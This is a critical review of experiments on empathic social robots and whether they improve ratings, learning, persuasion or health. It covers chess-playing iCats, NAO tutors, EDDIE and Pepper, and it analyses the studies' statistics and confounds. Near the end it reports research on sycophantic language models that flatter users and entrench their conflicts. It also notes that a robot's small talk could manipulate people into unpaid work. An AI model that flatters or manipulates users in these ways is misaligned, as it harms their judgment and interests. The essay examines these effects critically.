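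Pang and colleagues also measured distress recovery, which is how often a user's turn with negative valence was followed by a less negative one. This happened 72% of the time with the control and 100% of the time with the full system. But people who have just said something very negative will often say something less negative next, whatever the robot does, as the figure for the control suggests. Across all turns, valence rose very slightly from one turn to the next with the control (0.007) and fell slightly with the full system (−0.025). Their discussion doesn't mention this result, which favours the control. They report no significance tests for any of these differences, and five short conversations per version are too few to show which pattern would last.

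### Would a larger language model help?

If conditioning offers only uncertain gains, designers might instead try a more capable model. In *Diminishing Returns of Intelligence* (Volf and Frederiksen, 2026), 19 people talked for two minutes with each of three versions of an animated face on a laptop. The versions used Qwen3-VL language models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All three had the same instructions to be "friendly, funny and social" and to keep their replies short.

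People then ranked the versions by enjoyment, naturalness, intelligence and humour. They showed no significant overall preference for the largest model on any of these. Volf and Frederiksen say they set out to study likability and trust, but they report no results for either. Enjoying a conversation is close to liking the speaker but not the same, so the study does not show that larger models are no more likeable. It also did not measure whether the replies were empathic or suited people's feelings. The face was also a screen agent, although the paper describes it as a robot.

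The study found no clear benefit from a larger model, although its title implies that size brings diminishing benefits. With nineteen participants, it could easily have missed a modest one. Very short replies also leave a larger model little room to do better, and two minutes of small talk rarely include anything difficult to respond to. A language model's skill may matter more when someone describes a complicated family argument than when they say hello.

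In a separate test, the middle-sized model was the slowest, taking 2.7 seconds to complete a reply, compared with 2.0 seconds for the smallest and 2.3 for the largest. The largest model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about three billion for each word it generates, which probably explains why it was faster than the middle one. Each version always had its own face colour, so colour could also have influenced people's choices.

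People who used AI more often tended to rank the largest model higher for intelligence (correlation of magnitude 0.62, p = .005), perhaps because experienced users notice differences that others miss. But three background questions, four rankings and three models allow 36 such correlations, so the finding needs confirmation from a new study. The experiment also included none of the leading models of 2026. It suggests only that, for brief small talk, robot designers should not assume that replacing a small model with a moderately larger one will make a noticeable difference.

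### How accurate does the robot have to be?

Emotion recognition is imperfect, so it matters whether mistakes spoil a robot's attempts at empathy. In *Studying Effects of Incorporating Automated Affect Perception with Spoken Dialog*, Mollahosseini, Abdollahi and Mahoor (2018) tested this with Ryan, a companion robot that talked with people about videos they had watched, choosing among prepared lines according to the viewer's facial expression. The sixteen participants rated the empathic robot higher for empathy and likeability than a version that ignored their expressions.

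In one condition, a human observer instead of the software identified the expressions. People rated the robot about as empathic and likeable with the inaccurate software as with the human. Mollahosseini and colleagues conclude that the software's accuracy was not a limiting factor.

One possible reason is that people see only the robot's reply, not its guess. If Ryan mistakes a viewer's sadness for fear and says that the video was upsetting, the viewer has no reason to notice an error. The viewer would be much more likely to notice if Ryan mistook sadness for amusement. Both errors lower a system's overall accuracy equally, although only the second is likely to offend. The study had only 16 participants, so it may also have missed a real advantage for the human observer, and it does not show that accuracy is unimportant. Cramer and colleagues found that viewers trusted a robot less when its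 response didn't fit the person's feelings.

### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Expressiveness may also change how people react to a robot's errors. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, using Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* gives further details. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said things like "uh-huh". The other half met a motionless Pepper that used the same script without these signals.

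Each man had two error-free interactions with the robot, followed by one in which it made mistakes. They chatted about topics such as travel, chose items for survival on a desert island and ranked five paintings. The robot argued for different choices, and the researchers recorded how often the men changed their minds to agree. In the third interaction, the robot made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted and asked the men to repeat themselves.

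Trust fell sharply for both versions, and the robot's influence over decisions fell by more than half. People should give less weight to an adviser whose reasons make no sense, so the drop in influence doesn't necessarily mean the relationship was damaged. According to a quotation in George Mason University's account of the study, trust "must be calibrated rather than simply maximized".

The versions differed more clearly in the men's brains and hormones. Sensors on the forehead showed more activity in areas involved in thinking about other people's minds when the expressive robot made errors. The men's levels of oxytocin, a hormone associated with social bonding, also rose. Men with higher oxytocin trusted the expressive robot less and took its advice less often. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that oxytocin was a sign of vigilance here rather than affection. This is a correlation in about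 25 people, so it can't show that the hormone made anyone suspicious.

Accounts of the study differ in how strongly they state its main lesson. According to the abstract, expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". But Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, an article by members of the same team, write that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive, and that expressiveness instead changed how people's brains handled the errors. The data can fit both statements if the connection between brain, hormone, trust and behaviour appeared only with the expressive robot, as Drexel University reports. But that pattern comes from exploratory analyses and is weaker evidence than a direct comparison showing that the expressive robot lost more trust.

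The errors also came at the end of a long session, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the fall in trust. Further analyses by Topoglu and colleagues that varied the order gave small but consistent support for the same pattern.

The expressive Pepper nodded and said "uh-huh" to show attention, but it didn't respond to what people felt. Its mistakes were illogical or rude behaviour rather than misreadings of emotion. An empathic robot might lose more trust than Pepper did, because someone who has just confided in it has more reason to mind being interrupted. Or people might forgive it more readily, as they seem to have done when Furhat interrupted their accounts of pain with a sympathetic remark.

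## Do the effects last, and do they change what people do?

Most of the participants so far had only just met the robot, and few spent more than an hour with it. A robot that sympathises with your exam nerves might be charming at first but become tiresome by the third week, once you have heard all its phrases. You might also call it kind without following any of its suggestions.

Robots can lose their appeal. *Empathic Robots for Long-term Interaction* (Leite, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) describes a robot called Robovie that spent two weeks in a Japanese elementary school, where most children lost interest after the first week. In a later trial, Robovie appeared to develop over time and told children things about itself, and their interest lasted beyond the second week, though it declined slightly.

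In a study Leite and colleagues published in 2009, an iCat played chess with people over five sessions and showed emotions about its own game, so it looked pleased when it was doing well. The players' ratings fell on three aspects of social presence: how much they and the robot paid attention to each other, affected each other's feelings, and affected each other's behaviour. The 2014 study tested whether an empathic iCat could prevent this decline.

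### Five weeks of chess at school

Sixteen children aged 8 and 9 at a Portuguese school played chess against the iCat in weekly sessions of about 20 minutes for five weeks. In the adult chess experiment, the robot had used only the board position. This version also used visual cues from the child to estimate whether the child felt good or bad, and after each move it showed a facial expression that fitted the child's situation.

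If the child seemed unhappy, the iCat also offered support by suggesting a move, praising the child, saying "Come on, I still believe in you!" or deliberately playing badly. It greeted children by name and remembered who had won the last game.

The children completed questionnaires in the first and fifth weeks. Their ratings of engagement, help, self-validation and social presence stayed about the same overall. Of the three aspects that had fallen in the earlier study, two stayed about the same and the third, how much the child and the robot affected each other's behaviour, rose.

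In the interviews, children preferred praise and encouragement to practical help. They often thought the robot's deliberate bad moves were mistakes. One child complained, "He let me capture his Queen, and I didn't understand why!" Seven of the sixteen said the weirdest thing the robot did was joke that people who are unlucky at chess are lucky in love. Leite and colleagues suggest that the humour became repetitive, since the robot knew only two jokes.

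The study had no control group, which Leite and colleagues attribute to limited time and resources. They say they kept the design close to that of the earlier study so that they could compare the results, but the new iCat differed from the old one in several ways besides empathy. A child might have stayed interested because the robot remembered last week's game or gave useful advice. The group had also compared empathic and non-empathic versions of this robot directly in a study published in 2012. Children viewed the empathic version more positively, but they met it only once.

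An experimenter brought each child to the robot at a scheduled time, so their attendance does not show that they would have chosen to come back. The exercises in the first and fifth weeks were both easy, with the child starting at an advantage. This makes the two weeks comparable, but the children did not rate the robot after the harder games, when they probably needed more support.

The month-long trial of Laura, the exercise adviser, is better evidence that such effects can last because it had a comparison group. However, Laura was an on-screen character, not a robot, and did much more than sympathise.

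### Can similar scores hide a change?

Leite and colleagues wanted to show that the children's ratings had not changed. A nonsignificant difference would not have shown this, so they compared the 95% confidence intervals for the two weeks. Most of the intervals overlapped, which they took as "strong evidence" that the answers were equivalent.

Overlapping confidence intervals are only weak evidence that ratings stayed the same. Suppose that 16 children rated a robot on a five-point scale, and their average rating fell from 4.5 in the first week to 3.8 in the fifth, with a standard deviation of 0.8 in each week. The 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from about 4.1 to 4.9 in the first week and from 3.4 to 4.2 in the fifth. But the same children answered both times, so the analysis should use the change in each child's rating. If the two weeks' ratings had a correlation of 0.5,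 the interval for the average fall would run from about 0.3 to 1.1, with a p-value of about .003, which is clear evidence of a decline.

To show equivalence, researchers should first decide how large a change would matter, such as half a point, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the change, conventionally 90%, lies within that margin. Leite and colleagues did not set a margin. In the example above, the result for 16 children would pass this check only if their average changed by less than about 0.15 points.

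Very high scores can also hide a decline. A child who would have rated the robot above the maximum of five in the first week, had the scale allowed it, could become much less enthusiastic and still give it five in the last. Ratings for self-validation were high for every child in both weeks, so they had little room to rise and could easily have hidden a fall.

Scores were extremely high on the social support questions, which the children answered only in the fifth week. On a scale from 0 to 3, all sixteen children gave the top score to "I can count on iCat" and "iCat accepts me for who I am". The average for "iCat comforts me when I am upset" was 2.88, and the published standard deviation implies that fifteen children gave the top score and one gave 1.

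Leite and colleagues compare these results with the ratings 416 American children gave their peers. The iCat scored higher on all nine items, and they conclude that it seemed about as supportive as other children do. However, the American children were 13 on average and were thinking of any friend, classmate or teammate, while the Portuguese children were younger and had just played with a robot that praised them. The perfect score for "I can count on iCat" is also hard to take literally, because the robot could not move its own chess pieces.

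The researchers warn that children tend to please adults and feel pressure to behave well at school. They added interviews to the questionnaires partly to reduce this problem, but an adult conducted the interviews too, so a child who wants to please will probably do so in both.

### Do pupils learn more from an empathic robot?

*Empathic Robot for Group Learning* (Alves-Oliveira, Sequeira and colleagues, 2019) measured what pupils learned as well as what they said to each other. Sixty-three pupils, with an average age of almost 14, played a half-hour game about sustainable development. Twenty-two played in pairs with an empathic NAO robot as their tutor, 20 in pairs with a non-empathic one, and 21 in threes without a robot.

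The empathic robot estimated the pair's mood, adjusted its voice to theirs and looked precisely at whoever was speaking. The other version lacked these abilities but taught similar material, and it talked and gestured just as much, which makes it a fairer control than a robot that says only "OK".

The empathic robot did not improve the pupils' test results. Scores on a 12-question test fell slightly after the game in all three groups, from about 9.3 to between 7.9 and 8.4, and the groups did not differ significantly. The groups also did not differ in how many solutions the pupils chose for a sustainability problem or how many arguments they gave.

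The pupils talked somewhat differently in the three conditions. The researchers counted "meaningful conversations", in which someone objected to a move or took a position, as in "I disagree, without industry you cannot progress." These made up 25% of the coded remarks with the empathic robot (39 of 155), 12% with the non-empathic one (14 of 118) and 18% with no robot (22 of 120).

This is promising but not strong evidence. The paper reports p = .05 for the overall test, but the published test statistic corresponds to about .052, just above the usual .05 threshold. The test also treats the remarks as independent, although they came from only 28 groups and one argumentative pair could have made several of them. Pupils with no robot had more meaningful conversations than those with the non-empathic robot, so the results may partly reflect a dull robot discouraging discussion.

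Alves-Oliveira and colleagues then put the empathic robot in a classroom for two months. The pupils showed no significant learning gains, but they began to make more sustainable choices in the game, a change that practice alone could have produced.

### An empathic robot that did not persuade

In the 2025 NAO study cited earlier, Buracchio and colleagues tested whether matching a person's emotions would make a robot more persuasive. The robot interviewed 42 university students about their study habits for 15 to 20 minutes. It recommended sleeping seven to nine hours and drinking coffee only in moderation.

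Google's speech recognition transcribed each student's answer, and DeepL translated it into English. A program called DEGARI 2.0 then identified the main emotion from the words, and the robot chose its next line from eight prepared versions, one for each emotion. If a student said she had been terrified before her last exam, for example, the robot might ask its next question in a fearful style while its eyes turned purple. ChatGPT had written the versions in advance, because writing them during the conversation took more than ten seconds and sometimes changed the meaning of the question. The control robot used neutral lines and had its eye lights off.

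The researchers assigned 27 students to the emotional robot and 15 to the neutral one, but analysed only 19 of the 27. They excluded five because of technical faults and three because the robot scored below 75% for matching their emotions. The robot got a full point for the right emotion and half a point for a similar one.

These exclusions favour the emotional robot, since they remove the people for whom it worked badly. One of the excluded students felt that the robot had not fully understood the answers. The exclusions also undo part of the random assignment, because the remaining students may have been those who expressed their feelings more clearly. The results therefore show only how people react when the system works.

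The 19 students gave the emotional robot higher ratings than the control group gave the neutral one. The p-values below are recalculated from the published t-values:

| | Emotional | Neutral | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETS: emotional responsiveness | 29.1 | 22.3 | .002 |
| PETS: understanding and trust | 19.4 | 15.5 | .02 |
| AMS-Q: thinking and knowing | 25.5 | 21.5 | .04 |
| AMS-Q: emotions | 20.0 | 15.1 | .03 |
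| AMS-Q: desires and intentions | 21.9 | 19.3 | .25 |

The differences on PETS are large (d of about 1.2 for emotional responsiveness and about 0.8 for understanding and trust). The emotional robot also said things like "I've felt frustrated", so people unsurprisingly attributed emotions to it more readily.

The students did not become more likely to agree with the robot about sleep. Buracchio and colleagues report one significant change of opinion about caffeine. Agreement that moderate consumption helps academic performance rose from 2.9 to 3.6 out of 7, but their p-value of .158 is not significant.

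Afterwards, the experimenters offered each student a drink. About 54% of the emotional robot's group chose a caffeinated drink, compared with 27% of the control group. This difference was not significant either (p = .365), and successful persuasion would have led fewer students to choose caffeine. When asked, 20% of the emotional robot's group said they had avoided coffee because of the conversation, compared with 47% of the control group.

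One result does favour the emotional robot. Eight of its original 27 students said they would change how they studied, compared with none of the 15 in the control group (two-sided exact test, p ≈ .035). However, this was one of many comparisons, and the students may not have followed through.

Three people also rated how emotional and how personal each of the students' answers was. The two groups did not differ significantly overall on either measure. Buracchio and colleagues report differences at a few points in the conversation, but some of their figures are impossible, such as averages of 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5.

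The study shows that people can find a robot considerably more empathic without any clear sign that they follow its advice or open up to it. Emotional matching may still influence behaviour, because with groups of 19 and 15 the study would reliably detect only very large effects (d of about 1).

### More attention without more perceived empathy

Johanson, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Robot Attentional Behaviors on User Perceptions and Behaviors*, found almost the reverse. They randomly assigned 181 people to four versions of a NAO robot playing a medical receptionist. Participants followed a script for about three minutes, in which they checked in for an appointment, forgot their doctor's name and asked for a prescription.

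One version of the robot leaned forward while the person spoke. Another talked about itself. It said it was a little nervous, and when the person forgot the doctor's name, it said, "I forget things too sometimes". A third lowered its voice to sound sad when the prescription wasn't ready and raised it to sound happy when it could help. The neutral version did none of these things.

| | Neutral | Changing voice | Self-disclosure | Leaning forward |
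|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the robot | 69% | 73% | 76% | 79% |
| People who leaned towards it | 18% | 39% | 47% | 67% |
| People who laughed | 18% | 20% | 47% | 21% |
| Perceived empathy (average score) | 42.0 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 44.2 |

People looked at the robot significantly longer when it leaned forward or disclosed something than when it was neutral. The difference between the leaning and neutral versions was about ten percentage points, or about 18 seconds of a three-minute conversation. However, the four versions did not differ significantly in how empathic (p = .13) or attentive people thought the robot was.

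Johanson and colleagues offer several explanations. Most participants (148 of the 181) had never interacted with a robot, so they had nothing to compare it with. Their excitement may also have pushed all the ratings up, or the questionnaires may have been less sensitive than the behavioural measures.

A simpler explanation is that people look at things that move. Participants may have looked up from their script because the robot suddenly leaned towards them, without feeling any more understood. Similarly, people mostly laughed at the robot's remark about forgetting things, which may just have been funny.

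The version with the changing voice came closest to expressing emotions about the person's situation, but it had the least effect. Participants who heard it were more likely than the others to call the robot boring. The 15% change in pitch may have been too subtle, although nine out of ten people in a separate check recognised it.

The study may also have missed a modest effect on perceived empathy. The leaning and neutral versions differed by a d of about 0.35. With about 45 people in each group, a simple comparison would detect a true difference of that size only a little over a third of the time.

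### Helping a robot that says "me too"

Kühnlenz, Sosnowski and colleagues in Munich tested whether people would do more for a robot that shared their mood (*Increasing Helpfulness towards a Robot by Emotional Adaption to the User*). They drew on research suggesting that we are more willing to help someone we empathise with if we also feel similar to them. Their robot, EDDIE, was an expressive head with some animal-like features.

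The 84 participants first rated their mood in a questionnaire. EDDIE then asked some of them how they were and replied either "me too" or "ok". In two of the four groups, it also shifted its facial expressions and tone of voice towards the mood the person had reported. Everyone then played a guessing game with EDDIE, which praised them and said the experiment was over.

EDDIE then asked people, as a favour, to look at up to 80 pictures of things like doors and stairs and type in what each one showed. The researchers deliberately made the task dull, and people could refuse it or stop at any time after the first five pictures.

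| EDDIE's reply | Face and voice matched mood | Pictures labelled | Likeability (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Me too" | Yes | 53.3 | 3.90 |
| "Me too" | No | 48.6 | 3.93 |
| No small talk | Yes | 34.6 | 3.81 |
| "Ok" | No | 32.4 | 3.83 |

People who heard "me too" labelled significantly more pictures (p = .015), while matching the face and voice made no significant difference. In each of the two groups that did not hear "me too", six people refused to label any. The gap between the top and bottom rows has a d of about 0.7. (The published standard deviations are far too small to fit the t-values and are probably standard errors.)

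The robot received more help even though likeability hardly differed between the groups. People who heard "me too" found it more human-like and more alive. Kühnlenz and colleagues also asked how much people empathised with the robot, and this did not differ significantly either. They did not ask how empathic people found the robot.

The small talk may have worked for a reason unrelated to shared feelings. In the group with full matching, 17 of the 21 people answered EDDIE's question with something like "I'm fine, how are you?" "Me too" makes sense as a reply, whereas "ok" sounds as if the robot wasn't listening. People may have been less willing to do a favour for a robot that had ignored a polite question. The direct comparison between "me too" and "ok", without matching of face or voice, was also not quite significant (p = .086).

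*An Emotional Adaption Approach to increase Helpfulness towards a Robot* (Gonsior, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2012) had already reported the groups in the top and bottom rows. The later paper added the two middle groups, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

Unlike a high rating, this help took people's time and benefited the robot. If two words of small talk can get people to do considerably more unpaid work for a robot without making them like it more, designers could easily use the same method to get people to act against their own interests.

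### Do robots improve health or learning?

Most people care more about whether a robot makes patients healthier or helps pupils learn than about the behaviours measured so far. Two meta-analyses from 2026 cover such outcomes, but for robots in general, not for empathic behaviour.

Kim and Jeon, in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, found 34 randomised trials of care robots with 2,476 participants, and were able to combine results from 20 of them. The robots included humanoids like NAO and Pepper and robotic pets like PARO, which patients mainly touch. The comparison groups received, for example, ordinary care, another activity or a switched-off robot. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, a version of Cohen's d adjusted for small samples, and positive values favour the robots:

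| Outcome | Trials | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |
| Social-communicative skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 |

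Only the result for neuropsychiatric symptoms was significant, and it depended heavily on individual trials. When Kim and Jeon left out one trial at a time, the result lost significance in five of the six cases. They also estimated that the effect in a new setting would probably fall between −0.42 and 1.30, so a care home that bought a robot could see a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support using care robots routinely.

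All seven averages favour the robots, so we can't conclude that the robots don't work. But even a firm benefit would not show that empathy caused it. Stroking a robotic seal, for example, may calm someone with dementia because the seal is soft and responds to touch. The trials date from 2015 to 2024, so they provide little evidence about the newest robots with language models.

The results for learning are more encouraging. De Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026), in *Social robots*, analysed 78 studies that compared a robot with a control group. Robots improved learning considerably compared with no training at all (d = 0.75), but a textbook might do the same. The average effect compared with human teachers was smaller (d = 0.31) and varied widely. Robots that taught alongside a teacher had a strong positive effect (d = 0.88), while those that replaced the teacher had none (d = −0.06).

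A robot's role in the classroom can therefore make a large difference to how effective it appears. If one class had an empathic robot as an assistant and another had only its teacher, the first class might well learn more even if the empathy contributed nothing. Alves-Oliveira and colleagues avoided this problem by giving some pupils a similar robot without empathy.

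## Could something other than empathy explain the ratings?

An empathic robot usually differs from the control robot in several ways. It may praise people, take their side, talk more, move more and sound livelier, and any of these could raise its ratings even if participants didn't care whether it responded to their feelings.

### Praise

The sympathetic iCat told a losing player that she had played well, which most people like to hear from anyone. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, tested whether compliments from a computer work. Forty-one people played a game in which the computer tried to guess the animal they were thinking of. When it guessed wrong, the player typed in a question to help it next time, and the computer complimented some players on their questions. The experimenters told one group that these compliments had a basis and another that they had none.

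People who received compliments felt better than people who received generic feedback, and they thought more highly of the computer and their own performance. Those who knew the compliments were empty responded much like those who thought they were sincere. If robots have the same effect, "You played well" could make a chess player like the iCat more even if she knew it said so at random. But the experiment had only about 14 people per group, so it could easily have missed an advantage for sincere praise.

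Later results are mixed. Miura and Nittono, in *Effects of a computer's messages on the user's feeling and action selection*, repeated the guessing game with Japanese students and added a computer that criticised their questions. They analysed the answers of 50 students, who rated from 1 to 7 how kind and approachable the computer was. The flattering computer averaged 4.61, the one that made no comment 4.58 and the critical one 3.69. Flattery made the students calmer but did not make them like the computer more.

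In a separate quiz experiment with 72 students, neither flattery nor criticism significantly changed liking. Some of the flattered students found the feedback hard to believe or annoying, and Miura and Nittono suspect these students took it as sarcasm. Praise is therefore a possible but unreliable explanation for an empathic robot's ratings. To rule it out, researchers could have both versions of the robot give the same compliments equally often.

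### Taking the user's side

People may also favour a machine just because it is on their team. Miura and Nittono describe an experiment by Nass, Fogg and Moon in which people ranked twelve tools by importance, saw a computer's ranking and then revised their own. Those who believed their score depended on both their own performance and the computer's felt more like a team and rated the computer's performance more highly. According to *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of on-screen characters in online health programmes, people assigned to a blue team also think better of a blue computer than a green one and cooperate with it more.

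If a coloured label can make people like a computer without detecting their feelings, the iCat's support for one player might explain much of its success with that player.

Taking sides can also alienate the person on the other side. HKUST (2016), the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes research in which people who watched a customer being flattered turned against the flatterer, especially if the customer was similar to them. The researchers attribute this to envy. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, found that people worked longer for a computer that had helped them than for a different one, and also report signs of retaliation. The iCat encouraged only the comparison player's opponent, a fellow student, and its face was "against" the comparison player, so he had reasons for both envy and retaliation.

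These effects may be weaker in children. Chiasson (2004) found little evidence that praise or team membership affected children using computers, because the children responded positively whatever the computer did. The same tendency would also help explain the iCat's near-perfect scores at the Portuguese school.

A suitable control would be a robot that always supports the same player but doesn't respond to her feelings or the state of the game. For example, it could say "Come on, White!" every few minutes. If players liked this robot as much as the empathic one, loyalty would be enough to explain the ratings.

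### More talk, more movement

A robot has to say something to express sympathy, so it often talks more than the control version. Olivia's empathic conversations about the lost bag lasted nearly a minute longer than the others. The iCat at the school also greeted children by name, which does not require knowing how they feel. Longer speech and the use of names might make people feel that the robot is interested in them.

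There is little direct evidence for this explanation, and the Furhat robot that reflected back what people said did not make them feel closer to it. Researchers could also easily rule it out by matching how much the robots talk, gesture and use people's names. The study by Alves-Oliveira and colleagues already did this for talking and gesturing in its empathic and non-empathic tutors.

Movement is harder to match across conditions, because people may respond to its timing as well as its amount. Live Science's *People Respond to Computer's Flattery* describes an experiment in which on-screen characters argued a case, and some of them copied the listener's head movements after a four-second delay. Listeners found those characters more persuasive, although they did not notice the copying. If the other characters moved their heads just as much, the amount of movement alone can't explain the difference.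 But copying head movements is not empathy, so a robot could get higher ratings this way without responding to a person's feelings.

### Does the robot's body matter?

When a study uses the same robot for the empathic and comparison versions, the robot's appearance alone cannot explain why people prefer the empathic one. Appearance can still affect how much difference the empathic behaviour makes.

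In *Appearance of a Robot Affects the Impact of its Behaviour* (2016), Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues gave 58 Japanese students practice job interviews with one of two robots. Geminoid HI-2 is an android built as a copy of a real person. Robovie R2 has a head and hands but is obviously a machine. While the student answered questions such as "What is your biggest weakness?", a hidden operator made the robot show approval or disapproval. To show approval, the robot nodded, sometimes with an encouraging "un". To show disapproval, it shook its head, or nodded and said "asso", a rather rude way of showing lack of interest.

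The students rated the statement "I think the robot understands my feelings" from 1 to 7. The android's figures are calculated from the other published averages:

| | Approving | Disapproving |
|---|---|---|
| Robovie (machinelike) | 4.93 | 3.12 |
| Geminoid (humanlike) | 3.5 | 3.4 |

Approval made a difference of nearly two points for the machinelike robot and almost none for the android. Trust followed the same pattern. We may therefore learn little from an experiment with one robot about what the same behaviour would achieve in another.

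We can't conclude that human likeness caused the difference. Both robots spoke with the same synthetic voice, which may have suited Robovie but sounded wrong coming from a lifelike male android. Złotowski and colleagues also describe the android's face as stern, and a friendlier-looking android might have gained more from nodding.

The experiment also supports the explanation based on praise. Neither robot responded to the students' feelings. The approving Robovie only seemed to like their answers, yet students thought it understood their feelings better than the disapproving one did. Ratings on an empathy questionnaire can therefore reflect a robot's approval, at least when the questionnaire has a single item.

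At first, the robot's disapproval seems to have affected ratings more than its approval did. After a neutral chat before the interviews, the two groups of students gave average ratings of about 3.9 and 3.7, judging by the published figures. After the first interview, the average had risen to 4.17 in the approval group and fallen to 2.86 in the disapproval group. An interview is also more stressful than a chat about the weather, which may have lowered both ratings. Like the ridiculing robot in the study of embarrassment, a disapproving control can make an ordinary, pleasant robot look very empathic.

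More recent work tested a robot's face and voice separately. The University of Glasgow's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes how 24 people wore augmented-reality headsets that added different faces and sounds to a Qoobo, a soft cushion with a swinging tail. Participants ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed emotion, how appropriate they seemed and how much empathy they evoked for the robot. Animal-like and anime-style faces did well, and faces did more than sounds to create a connection.

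These rankings concern people's empathy for the robot, so they don't show which face makes a robot seem understanding. But the volunteers also said it was very important to read the robot's emotions correctly, and this had little influence on which designs they preferred. They found human sounds easier to read than animal sounds, yet liked the human sounds less. So researchers can't establish why people like an empathic robot just by asking, because people may sincerely give the wrong reason.

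### Novelty and helpful participants

Most participants in these studies had rarely, if ever, interacted with a robot, and the excitement may have raised their ratings. Heyselaar describes research in which people talked with a chatbot over three weeks and rated it as less likeable, and their interactions as less intimate, with each conversation. Children who at first learned more from a robot tutor than from traditional teaching had lost that advantage after three weeks.

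Novelty should raise the control robot's ratings too, so it does not by itself explain why the empathic version scores higher. It could if the empathic version has more to discover, such as extra faces and phrases, but then its advantage should shrink as people get used to them. Researchers can test this by having people meet each version repeatedly over several weeks. The job-interview study could not test it because all three meetings took place in a single session of about an hour.

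Participants may also try to help the experimenter, as the psychologist Martin Orne pointed out in 1962. Robot researchers sometimes take advantage of this willingness. In a preliminary study for *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), experimenters who wanted people to touch a robot asked them to stop it falling off a table. Someone who hears a robot say "You must be very worried" can probably guess that the experimenters hope she will find the robot caring.

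Miura and Nittono told their students that they were trying out an artificial intelligence, and asked at the end how far they had noticed the real purpose. On a ten-point scale, the flattered students averaged 4.00 and those who got no comments averaged 2.30, a nearly significant difference (p = .06). Praise may therefore give the purpose away, even with a cover story. But the flattered students did not like their computer more than the others did, so suspicion does not always produce the ratings the experimenter hopes for. Some people may even resist if they think the experimenter is trying to manipulate them.

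Replacing the human experimenter with a robot might reduce the pressure to be polite. *Can Robotic Experimenters help improve HRI Experiments?* (2023) tested this with a robot that led a simple exercise session. People's attitude to the robot averaged 3.67 with a human experimenter and 3.33 with a robotic one. This difference was not significant (p = .107), but it was about 0.6 standard deviations, so the study does not rule out an effect of politeness.

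A simpler precaution is to keep the person running the session from knowing which version the participant will meet. Researchers could also describe both versions to people who have never met the robot and ask them to predict the ratings. If the predictions matched the real results, the participants' ratings might also have come from guesswork. A match would not prove this, since people may correctly predict that they would like a kind robot.

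### Are praise and loyalty part of empathy?

Defenders of these experiments can reply that encouragement and loyalty are part of empathy rather than confounds. If a friend is upset about losing her queen, it is empathic to tell her that she can still recover, and it would be strange to recognise her distress and then calmly announce that White is losing. If the control robot were as warm and loyal as the empathic one, there might be no difference left worth studying.

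This is a good reply to anyone who wants to remove all kindness from the empathic robot. It also works if researchers claim only that people like the robot's behaviour as a whole, which is often what a designer needs to know. But many papers claim that people like the robot because it responds to their feelings. To judge that claim, we need to know whether people would like an equally kind robot that didn't respond to their feelings.

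Kindness and empathy also don't always occur together. A football supporter can be loyal to a team without noticing how any of the players feels, and a nurse can empathise with two quarrelling patients without supporting either. Empathy may sometimes even require disagreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied language models that excessively agree with, flatter or validate users. Cheng (2025) reported in an earlier version that people who discussed a real past conflict with such a model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. A friend who understood them well might have noticed that they missed the other person.

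Empathy often involves encouragement, but encouragement is empathic only if it fits what the person is going through. Researchers can separate the two by having a robot give encouragement that doesn't fit the person's situation.

### Why small studies exaggerate

Any such comparison needs enough people. The power of a study is its chance of producing a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test of two equal groups at the .05 level, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

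n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ d².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Since d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

| True effect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |

A study with 15 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about one standard deviation or larger. An effect of one standard deviation is very large. It would mean that about 84% of people who met the empathic robot rated it above the control's average. The chess and fairy-tale experiments had groups of about this size, and the fairy-tale experiment's main result was significant only in a one-sided test. Heyselaar planned for a medium effect using a slightly more exact calculation, which gave 64 people per group.

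*Crisis Ahead?* (2022), a review of whether results in human–robot interaction are likely to replicate, cites an average effect in social psychology of r = 0.21. This corresponds to a d of about 0.43, which would take about 85 people per group to detect. A power analysis can show in advance whether a study has too few participants, but Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) observe in *Have I Got the Power?* that most papers at recent conferences in the field reported none.

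When a small study finds a significant effect, its estimate of that effect is probably too high. Suppose that empathy really improves ratings by 0.5 standard deviations, and that 100 teams each test it with 15 people per group. In a study of this size, a difference must reach about 0.75 standard deviations to be significant. Only about 25 teams will find one that large, because chance exaggerated the effect in their samples. Their average estimate will be almost 1 standard deviation, nearly twice the true value.

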